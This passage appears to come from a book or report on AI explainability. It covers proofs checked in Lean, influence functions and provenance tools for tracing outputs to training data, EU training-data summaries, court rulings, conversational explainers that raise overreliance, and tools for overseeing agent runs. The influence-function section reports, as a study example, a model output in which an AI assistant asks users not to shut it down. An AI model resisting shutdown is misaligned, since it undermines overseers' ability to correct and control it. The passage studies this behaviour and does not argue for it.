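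A proof is harder to check when people disagree about what it should prove. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. OpenAI at first withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it. The committee later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes an existence proof like this one without further results. Lean can check whether the steps are valid, but it can't settle this dispute over what the theorem should say.

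A proof can also come with the wrong explanation. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper and Lean code. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can check the code without trusting the company. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that people did so with checkers they had built themselves, and the proof passed. But in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the code doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who reads the paper to understand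 the checked proof may therefore be studying a different, unchecked argument.

In this case, the certificate is sound but the explanation is unfaithful to it. Fok and Weld's view that faithfulness matters less than verifiability still holds for someone who only wants to use the theorem, but it fails for someone who wants to learn from the proof, which is one of the uses they left out of their thesis.

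An explanation can also come after the check. According to the blog post, other groups began using AI agents to derive and publish explanations of the Yang-Mills code within hours of its release. Lean can confirm the theorem, but not that these explanations describe the proof accurately or convey its main idea.

Many AI-written proofs don't come with a certificate. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. The Xena Project, Buzzard's effort to put mathematics into Lean, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of them came with checkable code. People have to check the other roughly 400 some other way. OpenAI warned that some of these could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and it is funding workshops to help people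 understand the major results. It also plans to improve the citations and exposition in future releases, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports. Mathematicians need this help because many of them find AI-written papers almost impossible to follow.

STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires every submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. Its committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The video gives reviewers some evidence that at least one person understands the paper, which checking a proof in Lean can't provide. However, a video can't show that a proof is correct, and an author could learn a script that a model wrote.

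## Tracing an output to training data and suppliers

An employee can check every fact in a rejection letter and still not know where one of its sentences came from. Suppose the letter invites the applicant to apply again in six months, although the bank has no such rule. The applicant waits, learns that there was no reason to, and complains. Five parties could have contributed to the sentence:

- A consumer-advice website published sample letters.
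- An AI company copied them, along with billions of other pages, and trained a base model on them.
- A software firm fine-tuned the base model, which means that it trained the model further, on 5,000 old letters from several lenders.
- The bank added its own instructions and a tool that fetches the applicant's file.
- The employee typed the request.

Schneider calls the record of such a history "lineage" and divides it into a "what", the data that caused the sentence, and a "who", the suppliers of the data, the model, the fine-tuning and the tools. Finding one may not help with the other. The bank could learn that the sentence came from the 5,000 letters without learning which lender wrote them, or get a full list of suppliers and still not know whose data was responsible.

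### Estimating the influence of a training example

The direct way to test a sample letter's effect is to delete it, train the model again and see whether "six months" becomes less likely. This takes a new training run for every document. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics into deep learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was a vision model with 300 million. The influence of a training example z on a quantity f is

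I(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

- θ* stands for the parameters of the trained model.
- f is whatever the user wants to explain, such as the log-probability of "six months" at that point in the letter. Its gradient, ∇f, gives the effect on f of a small change to each parameter.
- L is the loss on the training example, which is high when the model predicts the example badly. Training moves the parameters against its gradient, ∇L, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
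- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse accounts for all the other training data. One example can move the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it is steep.

Adding another copy of z to N training examples changes f by about I(z)/N, and removing z changes it by about −I(z)/N.

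A toy model shows how this works. Its one parameter, θ, is the waiting time it predicts, which is the average of the times in ten training letters, 5 months. With the loss ½(z − θ)², where z is the time in a letter, the Hessian is 1, so a letter with a time of 12 months has an influence of 12 − 5 = 7. Adding it should raise the prediction by 7/10 = 0.7 months. The true new average is 62/11 ≈ 5.64, a rise of 0.64. The estimate is slightly too high because the formula treats a curved relationship as a straight line.

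For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. It may also have no inverse, because many parameter settings can fit the data equally well and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced it with a similar matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and added a small constant to each diagonal entry so that an inverse exists.

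They then approximated this matrix with a method called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers. It builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has about a trillion entries, while the smaller ones have about a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the approximation's scale in each direction. The results were about as accurate as those of an older method that could take thousands of steps for each calculation.

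These changes also change what the estimate measures. It now approximates how the finished model would change if someone trained it a little more on the sample letter while keeping its parameters and other outputs close to what they are now. The owner of the advice website would rather know what a model trained without the letter would have written.

### What the estimates find

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many documents, which suggests that typical outputs don't come from memorising a few of them. Larger models also drew on less obvious sources. In one test, the output was an AI assistant's request that its users not shut it down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared phrases with this request, such as "continue existing", but had little else in common with it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a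 science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay and a story about a man close to death in a desert. However, the researchers could search only part of the training data and studied base models without fine-tuning, so they could not have traced anything to the software firm's 5,000 letters.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the top-scoring examples are the ones a model learned from. They removed every sentence with a particular feature from the training data, such as a type of grammatical construction or two names that together express a fact, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the model trained on all the data could answer a question, it had probably learned the answer from the removed sentences, so a good method should rank those sentences near the top.

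The share of the ten highest-scoring training examples that had the feature being tested was at most 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", 30% for pronouns such as "himself", and 35% for facts. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 19% of the top examples for a fact mentioned both names, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Some top examples were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably scored highly because of how the researchers scaled the scores.

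Not all of these are mistakes. A sentence that mentions only Paris may still make "Paris" a more likely answer, and most of the unexpected examples in the grammar tests were relevant in some indirect way. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on those facts by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, so the model could often get the answer without those sentences. The models were small, and the researchers trained each only once, although randomness in training affects influence estimates. They warn that errors could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame.

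*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found a similar gap in a model with 8 billion parameters. An ordinary text search was better than the best influence method at finding documents that stated a fact, partly because other documents can also affect the model's answer. The two kinds of result overlapped more as models improved. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the data. A high influence score is therefore a reason to investigate a document, but too weak a basis for demanding payment from anyone.

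### Searching for matching text

Even approximate influence functions are too slow to run on trillions of tokens whenever a user asks a question. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that looks for matching text instead. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. Given a response, the tool does the following:

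1. It finds every passage that appears word for word in the training data, ignoring passages that are part of a longer match or run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. To rank them, it multiplies together the frequencies of their tokens in the training data, so long passages with rare words come first.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
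4. It merges passages that overlap and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well they match the prompt and response as a whole.

For the largest of the three models it covers, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations, it took an average of 4.46 seconds to process a response of about 458 tokens. It is this fast because the researchers built an index in advance. The index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so a program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it searches. For 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

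If OLMo had written the bank's letter, the tool might highlight "apply again in six months" and show ten of the thousands of training documents that contain the phrase. The model might have written the same words even if it hadn't been trained on those ten. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. The tool is more useful for exploring the training data. In one example, it showed that a line in a story OLMo wrote, "I'm going on an adventure", also appears in fan fiction about hobbits.

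A document can also shape an output that does not match it word for word. If a model copies a program but renames the variables, each new name interrupts the matching text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code altered this way. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because the short fragments that still matched appeared in many other documents. A fine-tuned model that paraphrases a lender's letter would create the same problem.

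Searching training data for exact matches can miss the source of a passage that a model reproduces word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. It could still finish about 40% of the passages. Many had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Reproducing a long, unusual passage is therefore strong evidence that a model trained on something very similar, but the exact document may never have been in the data.

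### When no single image is responsible

Word-for-word matching doesn't work for pictures, which rarely repeat a training image pixel by pixel. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, asked a more basic question: does a generated picture depend on any one training image, person or artist at all? For a picture y, they defined the counterfactual radius as

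CR(y) = maxᵢ d(y, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the picture that the model would have made from the same random noise without item i in its training data, and d measures the difference between two pictures. If the radius is small, removing any one item leaves the picture almost unchanged.

One method avoids training a new model for every item by splitting a single model into parts, training each part on a different selection of the data and averaging the parts' outputs. Switching off the parts trained on an item then removes its influence. With four parts and two parts per artist, there are six possible pairs, so six artists can each have a different pair. If parts 1 and 2 were trained on artist A's work, switching them off removes A's influence completely but leaves at least one part trained on each other artist's work. Twenty parts, with ten for each item, would be enough for 184,756 items.

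Dai and Gifford trained 24 such models on between 256 and 162,770 images. The more images a model had seen, the smaller the average radius, whether an item was one image, all pictures of one person or all works by one artist. The radius also shrank when they divided the data into 96 groups and removed one group at a time. Each group's share stayed the same as the collection grew, so the radius wasn't shrinking just because one item is a smaller share of a larger collection.

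The results also show why looking for the most similar training image can mislead. One model trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones. When the researchers removed all of Jones's work, the model produced nearly the same picture.

Dai and Gifford conclude that tracing an output to a single item is practically impossible for today's diffusion models. This goes further than their experiments, since commercial models train on up to about a billion images. In one test, only 14 of 3,731 pictures had a radius of exactly zero, and those were simple black-and-white digits. They trained 1,282 models to check their method against ordinary retraining, but each used no more than 1,024 digits. They note that large commercial models still produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. Their work is strong evidence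 for the trend, but weaker evidence about any particular commercial model.

A small radius doesn't mean that the training data had no effect. Suppose two websites publish the same sample letter, and either one is enough to make the model write "six months". Removing one site changes nothing, so a test that removes them one at a time gives neither site any credit. The Shapley value would give each site half the credit. Dai and Gifford suspect that such redundancy explains their results, and they don't rule out tracing outputs to larger groups. *GUDA* estimates the effect of removing a whole group, such as all images in one style, by making a trained model unlearn it. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2026) looks for the training images behind one element of a picture, such as an object or a style.

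### Records of who supplied what

None of these methods can identify a supplier unless someone has recorded where the data came from. Good dataset documentation lists who collected the data, its sources and licences, and how it was filtered. Most commercial developers publish neither this documentation nor the data, whereas OLMo's developers publish both, with the data separated by stage of training.

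In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must include. For the six-month sentence, the summaries would reveal the following:

| Party | What a public summary would show |
|---|---|
| Advice website | Its domain name, if it is among the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content (smaller developers list fewer) |
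| Base-model developer | Its name, its main public datasets, and the amount of data within very broad ranges |
| Lenders | Possibly only a general description, since developers don't have to name private datasets that aren't publicly known |
| Software firm | The base model's name and the firm's own training content, if its changes are large enough to make it a provider under the Act |
| Bank and employee | Nothing about the bank's instructions or the applicant's file, unless the model learns from them |

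If a developer trained its model on another model's outputs, it has to name that model too. But the summary doesn't list individual works, so the website's owner could learn at most that the developer had used the site. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers answer enquiries about domains that aren't on the list. The template is a compromise between the interests of rights holders and the protection of trade secrets. It can help an owner decide whether to ask further questions, but it is less useful for proving that a particular letter mattered.

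The summaries vary widely in quality. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries its researchers found and 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one. AIAL has graded 64 summaries for transparency and usefulness. The best grades went mostly to smaller developers that emphasise openness, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. These grades reflect AIAL's own scoring method, and a good grade doesn't prove that a summary is true.

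The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Later that month, it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries or joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Companies that build on a model can get more information about it than the public can. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that model developers have to document certain information for these companies, which now have a channel for reporting suspected violations. The software firm may therefore be able to learn things about the base model that the applicant can't.

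Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on marking. A mark can be a signed record attached to a file, as in the C2PA standard, or a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the content itself. A signed record is lost if someone prints or retypes the letter, while a watermark in text can survive copying but weakens as people edit. Either can help to show that an AI system produced the letter, and a signed record can name the system, but neither identifies the training data behind a sentence.

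### Comparing suppliers

If the software firm has kept the base model and a record of each later change, it can test what each supplier contributed. It could generate 100 letters at each stage and count how many mention six months. Suppose 3 of the base model's letters do, compared with 80 from the fine-tuned model and 81 from the fine-tuned model with the bank's instructions. The likely cause is then the 5,000 letters used for fine-tuning. The firm can search those letters, or repeat the fine-tuning without one lender's letters. Doing the same with the billions of pages behind the base model would be impractical.

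The test won't always give such a clear answer. The bank's instruction to "suggest a next step" might produce the sentence only in combination with the old letters, and then both are causes. The bank probably can't run the test itself if it has access only to the finished system. Knowing the cause also doesn't settle who is accountable. The letters may have been accurate for the lenders that wrote them, the firm chose to train on them, and the bank sent out a rule it didn't have.

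### What courts have asked

Courts have begun to address similar questions in copyright cases. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a claim by GEMA, a German music-rights society, that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI didn't dispute that the lyrics were in its training data, and simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce them. The court compared the outputs with the originals and decided the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It found that the models had memorised them, and that both the memorisation and the outputs infringed copyright.

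OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The court held OpenAI responsible because the company had selected the training data and built and operated the models. Responsibility might have been harder to decide if the users had written elaborate prompts or another company had fine-tuned the model.

In the same month, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The court rejected the argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, since it doesn't store the photographs. But some generated pictures contained versions of Getty's watermark, which pointed to Getty as a supplier without identifying any particular photograph. The court found a limited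 infringement of Getty's trade marks because of these watermarks.

Both are first-instance rulings, and the two courts took different views of what a model contains. The courts relied on evidence much simpler than an influence score: a long match, an undisputed fact about the training data, a watermark and the place where the training happened. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributable outputs could help a developer deny "access" to a work, a key element in proving infringement. But a developer could have had access to a photograph even if removing it from the training data would change none of the model's outputs, and training records could show that access.

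Schneider describes how someone disputing a patent could argue that the invention was obvious because a model can reach it by basic reasoning from earlier knowledge. The challenger would want to show that the model didn't copy the invention from its training data. The model's own account of its reasoning would be weak evidence, since it may be unfaithful. Records showing that all its training data predates the patent would be much stronger evidence.

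## Explanations people can question and adapt

Suppose the bank runs every method described so far on a single rejection letter. For each sentence, the employee would get a list of the instructions that influenced it, the passages in the applicant's file it drew on, a confidence estimate and some similar training documents. This explanation would be many times longer than the letter, which is why Schneider wants explanations to be interactive. The employee usually knows best what is bothering her, so she should be able to choose what the system explains.

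An explanation is interactive if the user can ask for more or change what it covers, and personalized if the system adapts it to the user. The employee uses an interactive explanation when she asks why the letter leaves out the right to appeal, and then whether the length limit caused the omission. The system personalizes the explanation if, without being asked, it shows her the relevant clause of the bank's policy but gives the applicant a short account in plain English. Interaction works only if the user knows what to ask, and the employee won't ask about the appeal notice if she hasn't noticed it is missing. Personalization can also fail, if the system wrongly predicts what she needs.

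### How a conversational explainer works

TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues published in 2023, set the pattern for explainers that people can talk to. It answers questions about a classifier. As Schneider describes it, a language model translates each question into operations from a fixed set, such as finding the most important features or changing one of them. In newer designs, a general-purpose language model calls the explanation methods as tools. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, built one for credit decisions. If a rejected applicant asks "What would have got me approved?", a system of this kind goes through four steps:

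1. The language model works out what the applicant wants to know, which is how to change the result.
2. It picks a suitable method from its list, in this case a counterfactual explanation.
3. An ordinary program runs that method on the classifier and the applicant's data, and finds that £3,000 less debt would have been enough.
4. The language model puts the result into a sentence.

The £3,000 figure comes from a calculation, so the language model has less opportunity to invent it. The model can still misinterpret the question or overstate the answer. For example, "You were rejected because of your debt" overstates the result, because the calculation found only one change that would have reversed the decision, and more income might have reversed it too.

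A conversational explainer for the rejection letter would need other tools, such as ContextCite or prompt counterfactuals. These run the model dozens or hundreds of times for each question, so the conversation would be slow and expensive. Most experiments with conversational explainers have therefore used classifiers, so their results apply only indirectly to generated text.

### A loan experiment with five groups

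He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) ran the most detailed test in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* They asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications each, using 11 features such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants first decided on their own whether an applicant was creditworthy, then saw a classifier's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers picked the ten cases so that the classifier was right on seven. In a pilot study, people working without the classifier were right about 60% of the time.

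All five groups saw the same predictions, but with different explanations:

- The control group got no explanation.
- The dashboard group could switch between five explanation methods, including feature importance, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out changes to the application.
- The scripted-chat group used the same five methods through a chat with fixed options.
- The evaluative-chat group had a similar chat that also brought up the three features each participant had named as most important to their first decision.
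- The language-model group could type any question to an assistant that ran on GPT-4 and called the same five methods.

The table gives each group's averages. "Rightly switched" covers cases where the participant was wrong at first and the classifier was right. "Rightly kept" covers cases where the participant was right at first and the classifier was wrong.

| Group | Final accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Rightly switched | Rightly kept own answer | Mean time |
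|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Evaluative chat | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| Language model | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

Every kind of explanation made people agree with the classifier more and give up more of their own correct answers. The language-model group did this most, keeping only 11% of the correct answers that the classifier contradicted, significantly worse than the dashboard group's 29%. Only the scripted-chat group was significantly better than the control group at switching when it should. These gains and losses largely cancelled out, and final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. All five groups did worse than the 70% they would have scored by accepting every prediction.

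The language-model group also learned least about the classifier. He and colleagues measured objective understanding by comparing the three features each participant considered most important with the classifier's own ranking, calculated with SHAP. The language-model group scored significantly lower than the other three groups that had explanations, although it spent the longest on the task. Its 61 members asked 1,946 questions, about three per application, and the interface had suggested about 40% of them. Some participants asked the assistant whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy, which is closer to asking for a second opinion than for an explanation.

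The study's design makes the 11% less certain. The classifier was wrong on only three applications, so each participant's score for keeping correct answers depends on at most three decisions. The researchers also added the language-model group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan. But this score dropped by a large amount in all four groups with explanations, three of which were in the original plan.

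### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that participants had an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning they thought they understood the classifier in more detail than they did. Similarly, many people are sure they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A fluent answer from a chatbot could produce the same confidence about a classifier, and people who feel they understand a prediction have less reason to question it.

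The experiment fits this account but didn't test it. Participants who said that the explanations had improved their understanding of the features tended to keep fewer of their correct answers (a correlation of −0.29). But so did participants with better objective understanding (−0.30), which an illusion can't easily explain. The way objective understanding was scored may partly explain this second correlation, because the score rewards people for naming the same features as the classifier, and people who follow the classifier's advice may also adopt its priorities. The results clearly show that the explanations were persuasive, but they don't show why.

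They also make it hard to interpret studies that only ask people how well they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts from explanation methods, such as SHAP plots and heat maps. Each participant saw every chart once on its own and once with an explanatory text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were largest among people who rarely used explanation tools.

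Truss and colleagues didn't test whether participants could read the charts correctly or spot a wrong prediction. They accept that the texts may have improved understanding or only created an illusion of it. Participants spent about 5% longer on pages with a text, a difference too small to be statistically reliable, so some may have barely read it. The texts also did more than explain the charts, because the researchers had prompted for any relevant accuracy improvements and a conclusion about how the chart helps users. Beside a heat map of a circuit board, for example, participants read that such maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That could increase a participant's trust even if they still didn't know how to read the map.

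### Correcting a misreading

Xuan and colleagues studied a different kind of false understanding, in which people see things in an explanation that aren't there. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a feature-importance chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each ICE curve shows how the score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

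Participants usually read correctly what each explanation showed. When a question went beyond that, they usually guessed without realizing it. Several saw that a feature had lowered the score and concluded that the applicant should increase it. That conclusion doesn't follow from the chart, which might show that having two loans counted against the applicant but not whether having three would be better or worse. All nine participants also used the shape of the ICE curves to judge which features had mattered most to the current score.

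Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because a reader needs to know how the method works to recognize the limits of what it explains. Showing participants all three explanations together didn't reliably help, and some used one to confirm what they had misread in another. An ordinary conversational explainer gave participants the right information but didn't tell them why their earlier conclusions were wrong, so they often kept those conclusions.

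The researchers therefore added a check to their explainer, creating the Explanation Navigator. It has a written entry for each method covering what the method is for, how it works and what users can't infer from it. Suppose someone looking at the feature-importance chart asks whether the applicant should take out another loan. The system identifies this as a question about the effect of a change and finds that the chart doesn't show such effects. It explains this to the user and shows the ICE curve for the number of loans, which does show the effect.

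In an online experiment with 316 people, some participants saw only an explanation. Others could also ask a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation, and a third group used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this:

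| Explanation | Explanation only | With limits pointed out | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The Navigator also improved participants' answers to questions that the explanation could settle, so they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. For feature importance, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%. However, the Navigator's entries included mistakes from the interviews, and the test asked about the same kinds of mistake, which favoured the Navigator. Participants also took the test straight after practising, so we don't know how long the improvement would last.

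The experiment measured whether people understood an explanation's limits, but did not ask them to accept or reject the model's advice. A study by He and colleagues measured that decision, but its explainers didn't warn people about misreading the explanations. Nobody yet knows whether a system like the Navigator would help people keep more of their correct answers.

### Adapting to users or arguing with them

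An explainer could challenge the AI instead of correcting the user. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models act as devil's advocates. They would look for signs of bias, point out where an explanation is unreliable and offer other interpretations. For instance, if LIME and SHAP identified different features as most important, the language model would show both results and discuss why they differ, whereas an ordinary assistant might play down the difference. The paper gives example prompts for seven such strategies but reports no experiment.

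The evaluative chat in He and colleagues' study comes closest to testing a devil's advocate. It encouraged participants to compare their own reasons with the classifier's, and they kept 26% of their correct answers, against 23% with the ordinary scripted chat, a difference that wasn't significant. But this chat only pointed out where the reasons differed and never argued that the classifier might be wrong, so a real devil's advocate might do better. It might also persuade people to reject good advice. The classifier was right on seven applications out of ten, so an advocate that made people equally doubtful of every prediction could do more harm than good. To be useful, it would have to raise stronger doubts about wrong predictions than about right ones.

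The evaluative chat was also a simple form of personalization, since it used each participant's own three features, but it didn't improve trust or reliance. There are still good reasons to adapt explanations. In Truss and colleagues' study, people with little experience of explanation tools reported the largest benefit from added text, so a system could offer them more of it. The devil's-advocate proposal includes matching an explanation's depth to the user's expertise, with technical detail for a doctor and everyday language for a patient.

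It is hard to decide what the system should adapt towards. Suh and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance, but users liked those designs least. A system that learned from users' ratings would therefore tend to drop the features that protect them from overreliance. The people most at risk might also be the least likely to object, because in the loan experiment, participants who were more inclined to trust automation kept fewer of their correct answers.

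### Explaining a whole exchange

All these explainers deal with one output at a time, even when the user asks several questions about it. Suppose the rejection letter went through six rounds of revision. In the second round, the employee wrote "make it softer" and the model added an apology. In the fifth, she asked for a shorter letter and the model dropped the appeal notice. An explanation based only on her last message would miss both causes.

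When the interaction scope is a whole exchange, Schneider separates explaining how the exchange unfolded from explaining why it ended as it did. Explaining the ending may include explaining why a user gave up halfway. That decision can depend on the user's habits or a slow interface as well as on the model, so a method that examines only the model can't fully explain it. In Schneider's study of people negotiating with a language model, the researchers had to read and interpret the exchanges by hand.

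A program could treat each message as a part of the prompt and measure its effect in the usual way, but later messages depend on earlier ones. Without the apology, the letter might not have been too long, and the employee might never have asked for a shorter one. If the program deletes her second message and keeps her fifth, it creates a conversation that would probably not have taken place.

AI agents make exchanges much longer and take most of the steps without the user. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who asks an agent why step-by-step prompting improves accuracy on some tests and not on others. By the next morning, the agent has processed more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and produced 166 reports. It has also narrowed six families of models to two and chosen a scoring rule that threw out partly correct answers. Either choice could change the conclusion,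 but the researcher could ask about it only if she suspected that the agent had made it.

### Which step caused an action

One way to explain a long run is to pick an action and find the earlier steps that led to it. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) define this as a ranking problem. A run, or trajectory, is a sequence of components c₁, …, c_T. A component can be, for example, a user's message, a system instruction, an item from memory, or a tool call and its result. To explain the action c_t, a method scores each earlier component by how much it contributed to that action.

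*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a method that does this in two stages. It first measures how much more likely the action becomes as each component arrives, and then looks for the sentences responsible within the components that mattered most. Suppose a bank's agent rejects an application, and its probability of doing so develops as follows:

| Component | Probability of rejection after it | Gain in log-probability |
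|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | 0.05 | (starting point) |
| Bank's lending policy | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Applicant's file, with a manager's hostile note | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| Agent's own summary of the file | 0.82 | 0.02 |

The file gets most of the credit, and the second stage should pick out the manager's note. This calculation adds the components only in the order they occurred, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders. Using one order seems reasonable for an agent's run, where the order is part of what happened, but it can give a component too little credit if its effect appears only when a later component is added.

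Leave-one-out has the same weakness here as with duplicated training data. If the agent's summary repeats the hostile note, removing only the file may barely change the probability, so the file gets almost no credit. Such copies are likely to be common in long runs because agents often summarise their work as they go.

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 1,300 runs to compare such methods. Each run has a label for the main cause of one action, and some also have labels for the steps that passed the cause along. In the bank's example, the file would be the main cause and the summary would be one of those steps. Chen and colleagues tested one method that adds components in order and one that leaves them out, and the methods' performance varied substantially with the kind of run. A language model helped to write the labels, and people checked them. A high score therefore means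 that a method agrees with these judgements, which may differ from what would have happened without the component.

### Can people find the mistake?

Attribution helps only once someone has noticed an action that needs explaining. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, of whether people find errors in the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent shows a trace of its work, with its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

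In the first study, participants used the unmodified agent and found its trace long and repetitive. Even with their supervision, the agent made mistakes in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. One participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

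The second study compared three ways to summarise an agent's finished run. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the most with a specification. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A bank's agent could give the same impression with the summary "Checked income, checked debts, compared both with the lending policy", even if the income figure came from the wrong year.

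For the third study, the researchers designed an interface that shows what the task required and what the agent had assumed. They measured its effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Participants found errors faster than with the old trace (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). The study had only twelve participants, so the estimates are imprecise, but the pattern resembles the loan experiment, where explanations also made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

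Atlas displays an agent's run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with links between the research goal, each decision and the resulting files. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run with Atlas and another in a standard chat workspace, and reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the work less demanding. These reports are good evidence that people would like to use Atlas, but weak evidence that they would catch a scoring rule that threw out partly correct answers.

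In practice, people check only a little of what agents do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rough judgement. Better displays could at least direct those checks. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) converts an agent's log into a graph that links each tool call to the data it used and produced. With this graph, the bank employee could trace a suspicious income figure directly to the document it came from.

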